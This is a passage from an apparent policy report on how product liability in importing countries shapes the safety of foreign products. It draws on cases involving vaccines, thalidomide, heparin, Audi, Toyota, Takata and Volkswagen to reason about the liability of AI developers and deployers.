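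*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) examines what this did to prices and safety. The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus had been the main target of lawsuits because of its whooping cough component, so a vaccine without that component makes a good comparison. In 1975 the combined vaccine cost 76 cents a dose and the one without the whooping cough component cost 74. By 1986 the gap had grown to nearly 96% of the combined vaccine's price.

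After the reform, the price of the heavily litigated vaccine fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995, adjusted for inflation and excluding the tax. The price of the measles vaccine fell by 31% and that of the mumps vaccine by 22%. The prices of two vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits stayed level or rose. This is better evidence than the comparison with Canada, because the country, the buyers and the price rules stayed the same while liability changed.

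The evidence on safety is much weaker. Philipson and colleagues counted reports of adverse events between 1990 and 2006. The five vaccines introduced before the reform averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the eight introduced after it averaged 9.28, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the loss of liability did not lead to more dangerous vaccines.

But the two groups protect against different diseases, so their rates would differ whatever the law was. Anyone can also file a report, and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the event. In the 1990s a safer whooping cough vaccine replaced the old one, yet the safer vaccine has 8.43 reports per 100,000 doses, against 4.35 for the old one. Since report rates rank these two vaccines in the wrong order, they can't rule out a modest loss of safety elsewhere.

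Patients received larger payments after the change, averaging about $1 million compared with about $420,000 in the early 1980s. Manning had estimated that under the old system companies spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient. The fund spent roughly six cents on lawyers for every dollar of compensation, not counting its own running costs.

Philipson and colleagues also estimate that the lower price of the most litigated vaccine increased its benefit to society by 11%. That figure assumes that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.25%, which seems much too high for a vaccine that every state requires for school.

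### More liability for manufacturers, more prescriptions from doctors

Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, studied a problem that any importing country could face. If one state puts more liability on a drug company that sells nationwide, the company may hardly notice, but a doctor who practises only in that state may feel safer.

Helland and colleagues linked insurance records on prescriptions of 1,227 drugs to state laws, using differences between the laws and changes in them from the late 1990s to 2007. Some states cap punitive damages, which mostly protects drug companies, and some cap awards for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, which protects doctors.

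| | Manufacturer liability low | Manufacturer liability high | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors protected by a cap | 1.849 | 1.753 | −5.2% |
| Doctors not protected | 1.771 | 1.902 | +7.4% |

The numbers are average prescriptions of each drug per 1,000 visits to a doctor. Doctors without a cap to protect them prescribed more when the manufacturer faced greater liability. The study estimates this increase at more than 20%, after adjusting for lasting differences between states, drugs and years. It found no significant effect where doctors were protected, but in the final version, Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020) report that prescriptions fell in those states.

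The reason is the way American drug lawsuits work. Patients usually claim that the manufacturer failed to warn doctors about a side effect, so they need a doctor to testify that the warning was inadequate. In 56% of the 665 drug trials that the study examined, the patient had also sued a doctor. If the manufacturer might owe punitive damages, which averaged $43 million when courts awarded them, the patient's lawyer has good reason to treat the doctor leniently in return for that testimony.

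Data on malpractice payments support this. In cases about medication errors, doctors paid around 14% less where punitive damages were uncapped, while payments in other malpractice cases did not change. The pattern is similar in one large insurer's records, where plastic surgeons paid in only 1.2% of claims about ruptured breast implants, compared with 11.5% of claims that did not involve an implant.

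The direction of the change in prescriptions is more believable than its size. An increase of more than 20% is surprisingly large, given that courts awarded punitive damages in only 4% of the trials, and the raw difference was about a third as large.

The study also does not show whether liability made drugs safer. It did not measure side effects, and extra prescriptions may help patients or harm them. It recorded drug prices but did not test whether liability changed them. It assumes that one state's law has little effect on a national manufacturer, and the results are consistent with that, but it did not directly measure what manufacturers did about safety.

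The same shift could happen with AI. Suppose a medical app causes €10 of expected harm per user each year, and courts everywhere make the developer pay 30% of it and the deployer 70%. The developer adds €3 to its worldwide price, so the deployer bears the full €10, with €3 in the price and €7 in liability. One small country then raises the developer's share to 80%. The worldwide price barely changes, so the deployer there now bears only €5, with €3 in the price and €2 in liability. The deployer has less reason to have a pharmacist check the answers, and the developer has hardly any more reason than before to improve the model.

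A country can avoid this by making the developer liable as well as the deployer, for instance by letting victims collect the full amount from either company. Even then, a deployer may take less care if it expects victims to sue the richer developer. Contracts that make deployers reimburse developers would restore some of the deployer's caution but reduce the developer's.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as an unusually safe sedative. West Germans could buy it without a prescription. Taken in early pregnancy, the drug caused severe malformations. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died. Other companies sold it abroad under licence, so children injured by the same drug had claims against different companies under different laws.

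| Country | Seller | What the victims received |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Grünenthal | DM 100 million from the company in a 1970 settlement. A later law added DM 100 million of public money and ended all claims against Grünenthal |
| Sweden | Astra | Yearly payments, under a settlement of 1969 |
| United Kingdom | Distillers | In 1968, 40% of full damages for 62 children. In 1973, about £20 million for the rest |
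| Australia and New Zealand | Distillers | Earlier settlements, then A$89 million in 2013 from Diageo, Distillers' successor |

Distillers was best known for whisky and gin. The children had a poor case under British law, because they had to prove carelessness and it was unclear whether anyone owed a duty to an unborn child. The larger settlement came after a newspaper campaign, threats of a boycott and pressure from the company's own shareholders. A company with well-known products in an importing country can be vulnerable to such pressure even where the law is weak.

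Distillers also tried to keep an Australian claim out of the Australian courts. In 1971 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's highest court of appeal, ruled that a child in New South Wales could sue the English company there. The judges reasoned that the company's failure to warn the child's mother about the drug had happened in New South Wales, where she bought it.

Grünenthal did better abroad than its distributors. In 2011 an Australian judge refused to send a victim's claim against it to Germany, but Diageo then settled the case and Grünenthal contributed nothing. In 2013 a Spanish court ordered Grünenthal to pay Spanish victims, but higher courts overturned the order because the claims were filed too late.

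None of these payments got the drug off the market. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany in November 1961, days after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that it was causing malformations, and Distillers followed within a week. No court had yet awarded compensation to a thalidomide child. Sales in Canada continued until March 1962.

The case is weak evidence about whether strong liability would have made Grünenthal test more carefully, since the company had little reason in 1957 to expect large claims from anywhere. It is better evidence about regulation. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the American applicant had not shown that it was safe. The applicant had already given samples to more than a thousand doctors, but only 17 American children are known to have been born with malformations from the drug. Many countries then introduced or tightened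 requirements for approval before sale. West Germany's 1976 medicines law did this and also made drug companies strictly liable, requiring them to carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

### Contaminated heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines. In the winter of 2007–2008, American dialysis patients began having sudden allergic reactions and dangerous drops in blood pressure after receiving it. Most of the suspect heparin came from Baxter, an American company that supplied about half of the national market. Baxter bought the active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL) in Wisconsin, whose Chinese joint venture made it from material collected by small workshops.

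Somebody in that chain had added a cheap substance that the standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. A pig disease had made the real ingredient scarce and expensive. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, though it could not tell how many the contaminant had caused. Authorities found contaminated heparin in at least ten other countries.

Patients and their families sued Baxter and SPL in American courts. In 2011 a jury in Chicago awarded $625,000 to the family of one man who had died, and the companies settled many other claims. Nobody established who had added the substance, and no Chinese workshop paid the victims. The lawsuits therefore made the companies that American courts could reach pay for a danger that began abroad, as Bamberger and Guzman recommend.

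Those companies already had strong reasons to be careful, since they faced American juries. Baxter had inspected the Chinese plant only months earlier, but the inspection missed the problem because the contamination probably happened before the material reached the plant, and the usual laboratory test could not detect it. The FDA had not inspected the plant because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

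Heparin did quickly become safer. By March 2008, scientists working with the FDA had identified the contaminant and published tests that could detect it. Heparin standards in the United States and elsewhere soon required such tests, which benefited patients in many countries. These changes came three years before the Chicago verdict. The threat of lawsuits may have made the companies more eager to cooperate, but the solution depended on knowledge that no single importer had.

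Liability seems to have done more where companies already knew how to prevent the harm. In *A Review of Tort Liability's Role in Food and Medical Product Regulation*, Chen describes a rise in American claims over contaminated food between the world wars. An association of canners recorded 151 claims in 1923 and 2,174 in 1939. Coca-Cola tried to reduce such claims by installing an automated system to wash and disinfect its bottles. An AI developer that faces claims over a known fault, such as dangerous advice about doses, is in a similar position to Coca-Cola. A developer whose model fails in a way that no existing test detects is in a position closer to Baxter's.

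### COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 and 2021, vaccine manufacturers asked governments to indemnify them against claims by vaccinated people. The manufacturers argued that they were quickly supplying new products to billions of people, so even very rare side effects could produce many claims. Rich countries were among those that agreed. The United States gave manufacturers broad immunity from lawsuits, and the EU's purchase contracts made member states cover most claims, with exceptions such as wilful misconduct.

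Governments with less bargaining power had trouble obtaining exceptions:

- Argentina passed a law in late 2020 that allowed indemnities but made manufacturers responsible for their own negligence. Pfizer would not sell on those terms. In July 2021 the government removed the reference to negligence by decree, and then bought 20 million doses.
- Brazil's health ministry complained in January 2021 that Pfizer wanted protection from liability for side effects, a guarantee backed by Brazilian assets abroad, and disputes heard outside Brazil. In March, with thousands of people dying each day, Brazil passed a law that let the government take on the liability. It ordered 100 million Pfizer doses the same month.
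- India did not give Pfizer an indemnity, and Pfizer never supplied its vaccine there. India could afford to refuse because its own companies were producing vaccines on an enormous scale.

The poorest countries got many of their doses through COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, and they also had to indemnify the manufacturers. In return, COVAX set up a no-fault compensation programme for 92 low- and middle-income countries and territories, funded by a charge of ten cents on each dose. People who suffered serious, lasting injuries, or the families of those who died, could apply without a lawyer. A panel decided whether the vaccine was the likely cause, and applicants did not have to prove a defect or carelessness.

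The payment was twelve times the country's annual GDP per person, multiplied by a factor for how severe the harm was. In a country with a GDP of $2,000 per person, a factor of 1 gave $24,000, compared with an average of about $1 million from the American fund for childhood vaccines. People who accepted the money gave up the right to sue. Those who declined it could sue, but if they won, their own government would have to pay.

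COVAX also kept some doses for refugees and others whom national programmes did not reach. Several manufacturers would not supply vaccines without an indemnity, and these people often had no government to sign one. By December 2021, COVAX had delivered fewer than 2 million doses from this reserve. The manufacturers' fear of liability kept vaccines from many of these people.

An indemnity brings the liability share in the developer's safety decision close to zero. It also makes the importing country pay for harm that the foreign product does, which is the reverse of what liability is supposed to do. The programme gave victims in poor countries a realistic way to get compensation, which many would not have had from their own courts. But it gave the manufacturers no financial reason to prevent injuries, since the charge was ten cents whether or not a vaccine hurt anyone.

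The vaccines were nevertheless safe for almost everyone. Regulators had required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before approval, and monitoring continued afterwards. In March 2021, European authorities detected rare but dangerous blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. Within weeks, despite the indemnities, many countries paused its use or limited it to older people.

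### Approval before sale, and what is different about AI

In Philipson and colleagues' model of approval before sale and liability, a company provides either the level of safety that the regulator requires or the level it would choose because of liability alone, whichever is higher. If the regulator's level is higher, abolishing liability lowers the price and leaves safety unchanged. If the level chosen because of liability is higher, abolishing liability reduces both safety and price.

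They think the first situation is normal for American medicines, partly because companies seldom run more clinical trials than the FDA requires. That would explain why vaccine prices fell after the 1988 reform without an obvious loss of safety. But the FDA depends on companies for much of its information. Garber concludes that liability discourages drug companies from withholding safety information from the FDA and from doctors, although it also encourages them to issue long warnings that do little good. Philipson and colleagues accept that where liability and regulation support each other in this way, cutting liability could reduce safety.

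Most importing countries have no comparable agency for AI, so s_R there is close to zero, apart from whatever the developer does to satisfy regulators elsewhere. The finding that liability added little to vaccine safety therefore doesn't apply to AI in those countries. A government that granted an AI developer an indemnity like the one Pfizer obtained in return for early access to a model would give up liability without the protection that clinical trials gave vaccine buyers.

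A drug manufacturer also has unusually few ways to respond to a lawsuit. It cannot remove a side effect from a molecule without making a different drug, which would need new trials. American courts recognise this and rarely let patients sue over a drug's design, so most cases concern the warning. An AI developer can retrain a hosted model, filter its answers or switch off a feature within weeks. The evidence from medicines therefore probably understates how much liability could change an AI product.

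The drug price findings probably overstate how much liability would change local prices for AI. Manning found a gap between American and Canadian drug prices, which was possible because drug companies can charge different amounts in each country. AI developers mostly sell API access at one price worldwide.

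## Whether lawsuits abroad change a design: imported vehicles

A carmaker can add a part or rewrite a car's software, which makes cars a better guide to AI than drug molecules are. Carmakers also sell similar models in many countries. The United States imports millions of cars a year, and its courts are very active in injury cases. If lawsuits in an importing country can change a foreign product, they should have done so there.

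### Why foreign carmakers answer American lawsuits

Toyota and Volkswagen have American factories, dealers and finance companies. An American court can enforce a judgment against this property without help from Japan or Germany, and neither company could refuse to pay without giving up a large market.

American law also makes it easier to deliver court papers. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that offers vehicles or vehicle parts for import must designate an agent to receive official notices and legal papers. The agent must be a permanent resident of the United States, according to a notice from NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. If the manufacturer names no agent, the papers can be delivered by posting them in the office of the Secretary of Transportation, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 30164*. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by failing to appoint an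 agent, a tactic that helped Clearview AI in Europe. A law on AI could easily include the same fallback.

But the duty may not help accident victims much. An older version of the law covered proceedings before the Secretary and lawsuits to enforce the safety rules. The revision notes on CustomsMobile describe the words that Congress later removed as "surplus", which suggests that Congress did not mean to widen the duty, and so some courts have refused to let injured people use the agent. Naming an agent also does not count as agreeing to be sued, though it would have under the bills that tried to extend the duty to makers of other products.

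Victims can often sue a foreign manufacturer more easily by delivering the court papers to its local subsidiary. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), a man whose parents had died in a car crash in Illinois sued the German manufacturer and delivered the papers to its American subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that this was enough if state law treated the subsidiary as the manufacturer's agent, so he did not have to send anything to Germany.

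NHTSA can order a recall whether or not anyone sues. The government can also make rules that block imports from a manufacturer that neglects its recall duties, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

A leading AI developer shares some of these features in a large importing country. It has customers it wants to keep, and it may have a subsidiary that can receive court papers. But it has no dealers, and unless it has built a data centre, it seldom owns anything there as valuable as a car factory. In the EU, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but few regulators elsewhere have clear recall powers over AI. A hosted model is easier to fix than a recalled car, because many owners never bring the car to a dealer. Open-weight models are harder to recall than cars because nobody keeps a register of who has a copy.

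### The Audi 5000 and the shift lock

From the late 1970s, American drivers reported that the Audi 5000, a West German luxury car, accelerated suddenly when they shifted out of park, and that the brakes did not stop it. By January 1987, NHTSA had received reports of five deaths and 271 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *250,000 Audis Recalled to Fix Surges in Speed*. A mother driving one of the cars in Ohio had hit and killed her six-year-old son while he was opening the garage door.

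Audi recalled cars in 1982 to keep the floor mat away from the accelerator, and in 1983 to raise the brake pedal. In May 1986 its American executives told angry owners that the drivers were probably pressing the wrong pedal and tended to be short. The executives proposed adjusting the pedals again, but that summer they offered a shift lock instead, which keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake. In January 1987 Audi agreed to recall 250,000 cars to fit the lock. The recall cost "well over $10 million", or more than $40 a car.

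Court awards probably did not force this decision. Wathen (1987), in *Audi*, attributes it to a network of accident victims, New York's attorney general, television coverage and falling sales. Wathen ran a consumer group that campaigned against Audi, but the dates support the account. Owners filed the two main class actions in 1987, after Audi had announced the shift lock, and the combined case was still waiting for trial in October 2009, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Audi Sudden Acceleration*.

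Individual lawsuits had mixed results. In *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (1989), Huber, a critic of the lawsuits, counted more than 140 pending cases with claims of over $5 billion. A jury rejected the Ohio mother's $48 million claim after witnesses testified that she had admitted her foot slipped off the brake. A California jury awarded $3.5 million against Audi over the placement of the pedals.

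Audi was probably more worried about losing customers. In spring 1987 it offered 150,000 owners $5,000 each towards a new car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audi offered some owners a $5,000 incentive* (1987). If just 2,000 had accepted, the discounts would have cost $10 million, about as much as the lowest estimate for the recall.

Audi was partly right about the drivers. Pollard and Sussman (1989), in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, studied ten models for the American government. They found no fault that could cause full engine power and brake failure together and then leave no trace, and concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. But the cars with the most complaints had pedals that were close together or felt alike, which made the mistake easier, so a car's design can be dangerous even when every part works.

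Between September 1986 and November 1988, complaints were about 60% less frequent for Audis with the lock than for those without it. The true benefit may be smaller, because complaints peaked when television covered the story, and more cars had the lock after the coverage had faded. The Center for Auto Safety also knew of more than 100 incidents in cars that already had the lock. Still, some benefit is very plausible, because the lock makes drivers put a foot on the brake before the car can move.

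Audi extended the recall to Canada and Sweden, where people had also died. Other manufacturers began adopting the lock in the late 1980s, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Automakers Agree to Add Brake to Shift Interlocks*. In 2006, 19 of them promised NHTSA that they would fit it, by a deadline that NHTSA gives as September 2010. They hoped to prevent legislation, but Congress wrote much the same requirement into law anyway. Some American cars therefore still lacked the lock about twenty years after Audi introduced it.

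### Toyota and the brake override

In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego with its accelerator caught on a floor mat and crashed, killing all four people inside. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled more than 10 million vehicles worldwide in 2009 and 2010 because of floor mats and sticking pedals, according to Claims Journal (2013).

A brake override cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals, so a trapped accelerator matters much less. Many people in the industry could not understand why Toyota had resisted it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota To Put Brake Override System In All Future Cars*. Toyota changed its policy in two steps:

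- In November 2009 it announced that it would reshape the pedals of the affected American cars and add the override to five models. The override would be standard on most new models by the end of 2010. Toyota (2009) added that it had no plan to offer the repair in other countries, because the problem concerned floor mats for the American market.
- In February 2010 the company's president promised the override on all future models worldwide (Toyoda (2010), in *Announcement by TMC President Akio Toyoda*).

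Most of the legal bills came later. In December 2012 Toyota agreed to settle claims that the recalls had reduced the value of owners' cars. It set aside $1.1 billion for the settlement and some related cases (Toyota 2012). The owners' lawyers valued the settlement at more than $1.6 billion. The settlement included $757 million in cash, of which $227 million was for legal fees and costs.

Injury cases continued separately. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed a Camry's electronics for a crash that had killed one woman and injured another. It awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. NASA engineers had looked for an electronic fault that could explain such crashes and found none. In 2014 the Justice Department announced that Toyota had admitted misleading customers and NHTSA about unintended acceleration and had accepted a $1.2 billion penalty.

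Toyota had promised the worldwide design change almost three years before the main settlement. It may have expected large claims, since owners were already suing in late 2009, but it also faced recalls, congressional hearings and bad publicity. The lawsuits had a clearer effect on cars already on the road. Under the settlement, Toyota had to offer the override free in an estimated 3.25 million American vehicles, according to Insurance Journal (2013). Competition for new buyers gives a company little reason to improve a car it sold five years ago. The settlement did not extend the offer to owners abroad.

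Other manufacturers followed Toyota. General Motors said in April 2010 that it would fit brake overrides globally by 2012, and Mazda and Nissan had similar plans, according to The Independent's *Brake override*. In 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring overrides by law, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 because every carmaker had installed them on all new vehicles, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. As a result, American law sets no stopping distance for a car with a stuck throttle, and a manufacturer could legally remove the override.

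### Takata's airbags

The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a cheap propellant that can break down after years of heat and humidity. It then burns too fast in a crash and bursts its metal case, sending fragments into the car. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and others elsewhere, including in Malaysia and Australia. Honda began recalling cars in 2008. Recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States and roughly 100 million worldwide.

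In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test results. It accepted a $1 billion penalty, made up of a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers. It filed for bankruptcy that June, and the $850 million had to come from the sale of its business. That money covered only a small part of what the recalls cost the carmakers. Seven of them, including Honda, Toyota and Ford, also paid about $1.5 billion to settle claims by owners whose cars had lost value.

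People injured by a defective Takata part in a Honda were fortunate that they could sue Honda, the richer company, whatever happened to Takata. With AI, it is often the supplier that is rich and the deployer that cannot pay.

The carmakers had strong reasons to check the inflators, and they had far more engineers than a software company that buys access to a model. They still missed the danger for years, partly because Takata had falsified its data. At least one rival supplier, Autoliv, recognized it. In the late 1990s General Motors asked Autoliv to match the price of Takata's inflator. The New York Times reported in 2016 that Autoliv's scientists tested the design and judged it too dangerous. Autoliv refused to copy it and lost business to Takata, which fits poorly with the theory that buyers' liability makes suppliers careful.

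Regulators and customers together ended the use of the design. In November 2015 NHTSA made Takata agree to phase out the most dangerous type of inflator, and Honda, its largest customer, said it would stop using Takata's front inflators in new models. Because carmakers buy the same parts for many markets, the change reached new cars in other countries.

Repairs to older cars varied much more between countries. Australia, whose last car factories had closed in 2017, ordered a recall in 2018 after a death in Sydney. By the end of 2020, carmakers had dealt with nearly all of the roughly four million airbags it covered. The French government ordered owners of every affected Citroën C3 to stop driving them only after an exploding airbag killed a woman in her C3 in Reims in June 2025. So a country that imported all its new cars got the repairs done years before Citroën's home country did. In Australia,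 a government order brought about the repairs, rather than the threat of lawsuits.

### Volkswagen's diesel owners in America and Germany

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The case allows a rare comparison of what one company paid for the same misconduct in an importing country and at home, although it concerns deception and air pollution rather than accidents. Owners received money because Volkswagen had misled them about their cars, while people who breathed the fumes mostly received nothing.

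| | United States (2-litre cars) | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Cars affected | About 475,000 | About 2.4 million |
| Main settlement | 2016 | 2020 |
| Owners covered | Nearly all | About 260,000 |
| What an owner received | At least $5,100, plus either a repair or the car's value before the scandal in return for handing it back | €1,350 to €6,257, and the owner kept the car |

The German settlement was worth €830 million, an average of about €3,200 per owner. Some Germans did better by suing alone. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a buyer could return the car for the purchase price, minus an amount for the distance driven. But those owners had waited more than four years and had to sue, while most Americans only had to submit a claim.

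Regulators led the American case. After university researchers measured high emissions on the road, California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency pressed Volkswagen to explain them. They refused to approve its 2016 diesels, and in September 2015 the company confessed. The law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, so Volkswagen had good reason to settle quickly with the government and the owners together. In Germany, the regulator ordered a recall but accepted a software update as the repair for most cars. Consumers there could not bring a collective lawsuit until November 2018.

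An importing country can therefore make a foreign company pay car owners more than they would receive in the company's home country, though few importing countries have regulators that strong. The effect on the product also differed between the United States and Europe. Volkswagen bought back cars in the United States and stopped selling new diesels there. In Europe it went on selling new diesels and updated the old ones, which for most German drivers meant new software.

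### Whether lawsuits have made cars safer overall

In all these cases, lawsuits, recalls and bad publicity came close together, so it is hard to tell which changed the product. Researchers studying the whole industry have had the same problem.

John Graham's chapter in *The Liability Maze* (1991) is still the main attempt to answer the question. Graham found that liability had no measurable effect on American road deaths. Polinsky and Shavell report that in his estimates more liability went with slightly more deaths, though the result was not statistically significant. Graham did find that NHTSA's rules had been an important cause of the fall in deaths.

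But national death totals can miss a small effect from lawsuits. About 47,000 people died on American roads in 1988, the last year that Graham studied. If lawsuits had prevented 1% of deaths, they would have saved about 470 people a year, and ordinary changes in traffic, alcohol use and the economy could easily have hidden that effect.

Graham's case studies covered the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions that could slip out of park, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. Graham concluded that manufacturers acted mainly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators. Ford, for instance, modified older Pintos that the new fuel-tank rules did not cover, although lawyers could have used the repair as evidence against the company. But Graham called liability unnecessary only in the sense that other pressures would eventually have produced each improvement.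 Without liability, many people might have died before then.

Later research has not settled the question for cars. Viscusi reviews the evidence up to 2012 in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* and calls it mixed. He and Michael Moore found that companies in industries with moderate liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose, but that very high costs reduced research spending. The review also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that links limits on American lawsuits to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. That study excluded deaths involving motor vehicles, so it is not evidence that lawsuits make cars more dangerous.

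There is better evidence that recalls reduce accidents. Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva estimated in 2011 that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by roughly 1%. If a lawsuit leads to a recall, some of that benefit is due to the lawsuit, but the study does not separate recalls that resulted from lawsuits from other recalls.

The clearest example of a lawsuit that did lead to a recall involves an American manufacturer, General Motors. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. Her parents sued, and an engineer working for them discovered that the company had improved the ignition switch in later cars without changing the part number. The old switch could slip out of position, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. NHTSA had twice considered investigating and decided against it. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million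 cars, and its compensation fund later linked 124 deaths to the switch. Without the Meltons' lawsuit, the defect might have stayed hidden for years, so Graham's conclusion that liability was never necessary probably does not hold beyond the five original cases.

Engineers may also respond to lawsuits that they misremember. *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, by Castaing, then a senior engineer at Chrysler, describes a woman who locked herself in the boot of her car intending suicide, changed her mind, and spent nine days there. Castaing says a jury held the manufacturer liable for not fitting a release inside. In the reported case with those facts, *Daniell v. Ford* (1984), a judge ruled for Ford without a trial. American cars got the release because NHTSA required it from September 2001, after eleven children had suffocated in car boots in the summer of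 1998.

A better study would compare accident statistics from places where liability changed with those from places where it did not, but the more widely a lawsuit improves a design, the harder its effect is to find in those statistics. Toyota, for example, does not design a separate Camry for Ohio. If Ohio's courts become stricter and Toyota responds with a safer Camry, drivers in Indiana get it too, just as Canadians would get a safer American drug, and the comparison shows no effect.

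## When a safety change made for one country is applied everywhere

Toyota promised to include its brake override in new models worldwide, but it offered the free retrofit in its settlement only to American owners. A safety change to an AI model could likewise apply everywhere or only in the country that prompted it. Most of the research on what determines this is about EU regulation rather than lawsuits.

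### Bradford's five conditions

The EU regulates what companies sell in Europe, yet many companies follow its rules elsewhere too. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave this pattern its name. A shorter version of the article, Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions for it:

1. The market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
2. The regulator has the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
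3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. A company that already meets a stricter rule has nothing to change.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. European shoppers stay in Europe when toy standards rise, but investors can take their money elsewhere when taxes do.
5. One standard for the whole world suits the company better than several. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

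A company can meet EU rules in Europe and ignore them elsewhere, so a change spreads abroad when the company's product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that it is impractical to treat each market differently. The reason may be cost, as when Dow announced that all its chemicals would comply with the EU's chemicals regulation wherever it sold them. It may also be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended everywhere, even though the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge on only one continent. For technical reasons, Bradford gives the example of Google, which found it hard to separate its European data from the rest, but adds that new technology may remove such difficulties.

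Other products are easy to vary by country. Film companies gave DVDs region codes to sell different versions in different places, and a company that pays European wages in Europe can pay less elsewhere. Market size also varies by industry. EU rules on recycling old cars changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.

Bradford calls it a de facto effect when companies extend a standard to other countries on their own, and a de jure effect when other governments copy the law. A de facto effect can lead to a de jure one, because a company that has already paid to comply may lobby its own government to impose the same cost on its domestic competitors.

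Most importing countries have markets too small to meet the condition on market size. But liability does well on the fourth condition, because a claim arises where somebody is hurt. A developer that moves its headquarters out of California can still face a claim from a patient hurt in Cologne.

### Why liability spreads differently from regulation

The chemicals regulation specifies what a manufacturer must do. The manufacturer can do the same in Brazil, and a Brazilian laboratory can check the result. If a German court finds a chatbot defective, it orders the developer to pay the patient €200,000, and the developer decides what to change. It might retrain the model, block questions about doses, add a warning, or change nothing and pay the next patient too. A competitor that reads the judgment learns that the chatbot's answer was dangerous, but not necessarily how to prevent others like it.

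This also makes any response hard to detect. A researcher can check whether a chemical ban spread by looking for the banned substance. After a liability judgment, there is no specific change to look for, and companies improve their models all the time for other reasons.

Liability also differs from regulation in a way that Bradford's account does not cover. A product that satisfies the strictest regulation usually satisfies the others, but liability payments in different countries add up. This is why worldwide adoption of the safety measure in the worked example required reforms in both A and B. It therefore matters more whether other countries copy a liability reform than whether they copy a regulation. Once a company has reformulated its chemicals for Europe, a Japanese copy of the European rule changes little, but each additional country where victims can sue increases the damages an AI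 developer could owe.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that more than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, including Australia in 1992, Japan in 1995 and South Korea in 2000. China also borrowed from it. The directive was short and easy to understand, while American product law varied between states and had a reputation for expensive lawsuits.

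That reputation may explain both why governments liked the directive and why it had so little effect. In 2001 the European Commission could find barely a hundred court decisions under it from the previous fifteen years. A later evaluation counted at least 798 court claims between 2000 and 2016, fewer than 50 a year across the EU. The true number was probably higher, and many other claims were settled, but victims usually preferred to rely on older national laws. Siegmann and Anderljung also found little sign of litigation in the countries that had copied the directive, and a copied statute that is rarely used adds almost nothing to a developer's liability share.

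### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected from AI liability

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, before the Commission published its proposals on AI liability. They thought other governments would probably copy whatever the EU adopted, but they declined to make a firm forecast about whether companies would change their products outside Europe.

Nobody has shown clearly how much companies change in response to liability even at home, and if they make no safety changes there, they have none to apply in other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 review of the research that found limited and inconclusive evidence. Companies may have had little reason to respond because there have been so few claims under the 1985 directive.

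The company that pays must also be able to reduce the danger. The developer of a general model may be far from the person who gets hurt. It could buy insurance, raise its prices or pass the risk to deployers by contract, all without changing the model. The new directive lets victims claim directly against the developer, but this solves only part of the problem.

Finally, they found no evidence on whether the 1985 directive had changed products outside the EU. It may have done so unnoticed, since there is no sign that anybody kept track of such changes. If a German lawsuit had led a manufacturer to sell a safer ladder in Canada, the buyer there would have seen a better ladder but not the reason for it.

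They were more willing to predict which changes would spread if liability did produce them. A change early in development is expensive to make for one country only, because the developer then has to build and maintain two systems. A change whose cost is mostly fixed is cheap to extend to other countries once the developer has paid for it. They therefore thought a worldwide change more likely if liability led developers to alter how they train their models than if it led developers to adjust the interface or deployers to adjust their own products.

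After European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla restricted its Autopilot system in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere as they were.

### A test for extending a safety measure

These considerations fit into one comparison. Suppose a developer has decided to protect users in one country. It extends the measure to everyone else if

V < D + S

where V is the cost of running the measure for the other users, including any customers who leave because the product has become less useful to them. D is the cost of keeping a second version without the measure. S is what the measure would save the developer elsewhere in liability payments and lost sales. Early changes have a high D, and changes with mostly fixed costs have a low V.

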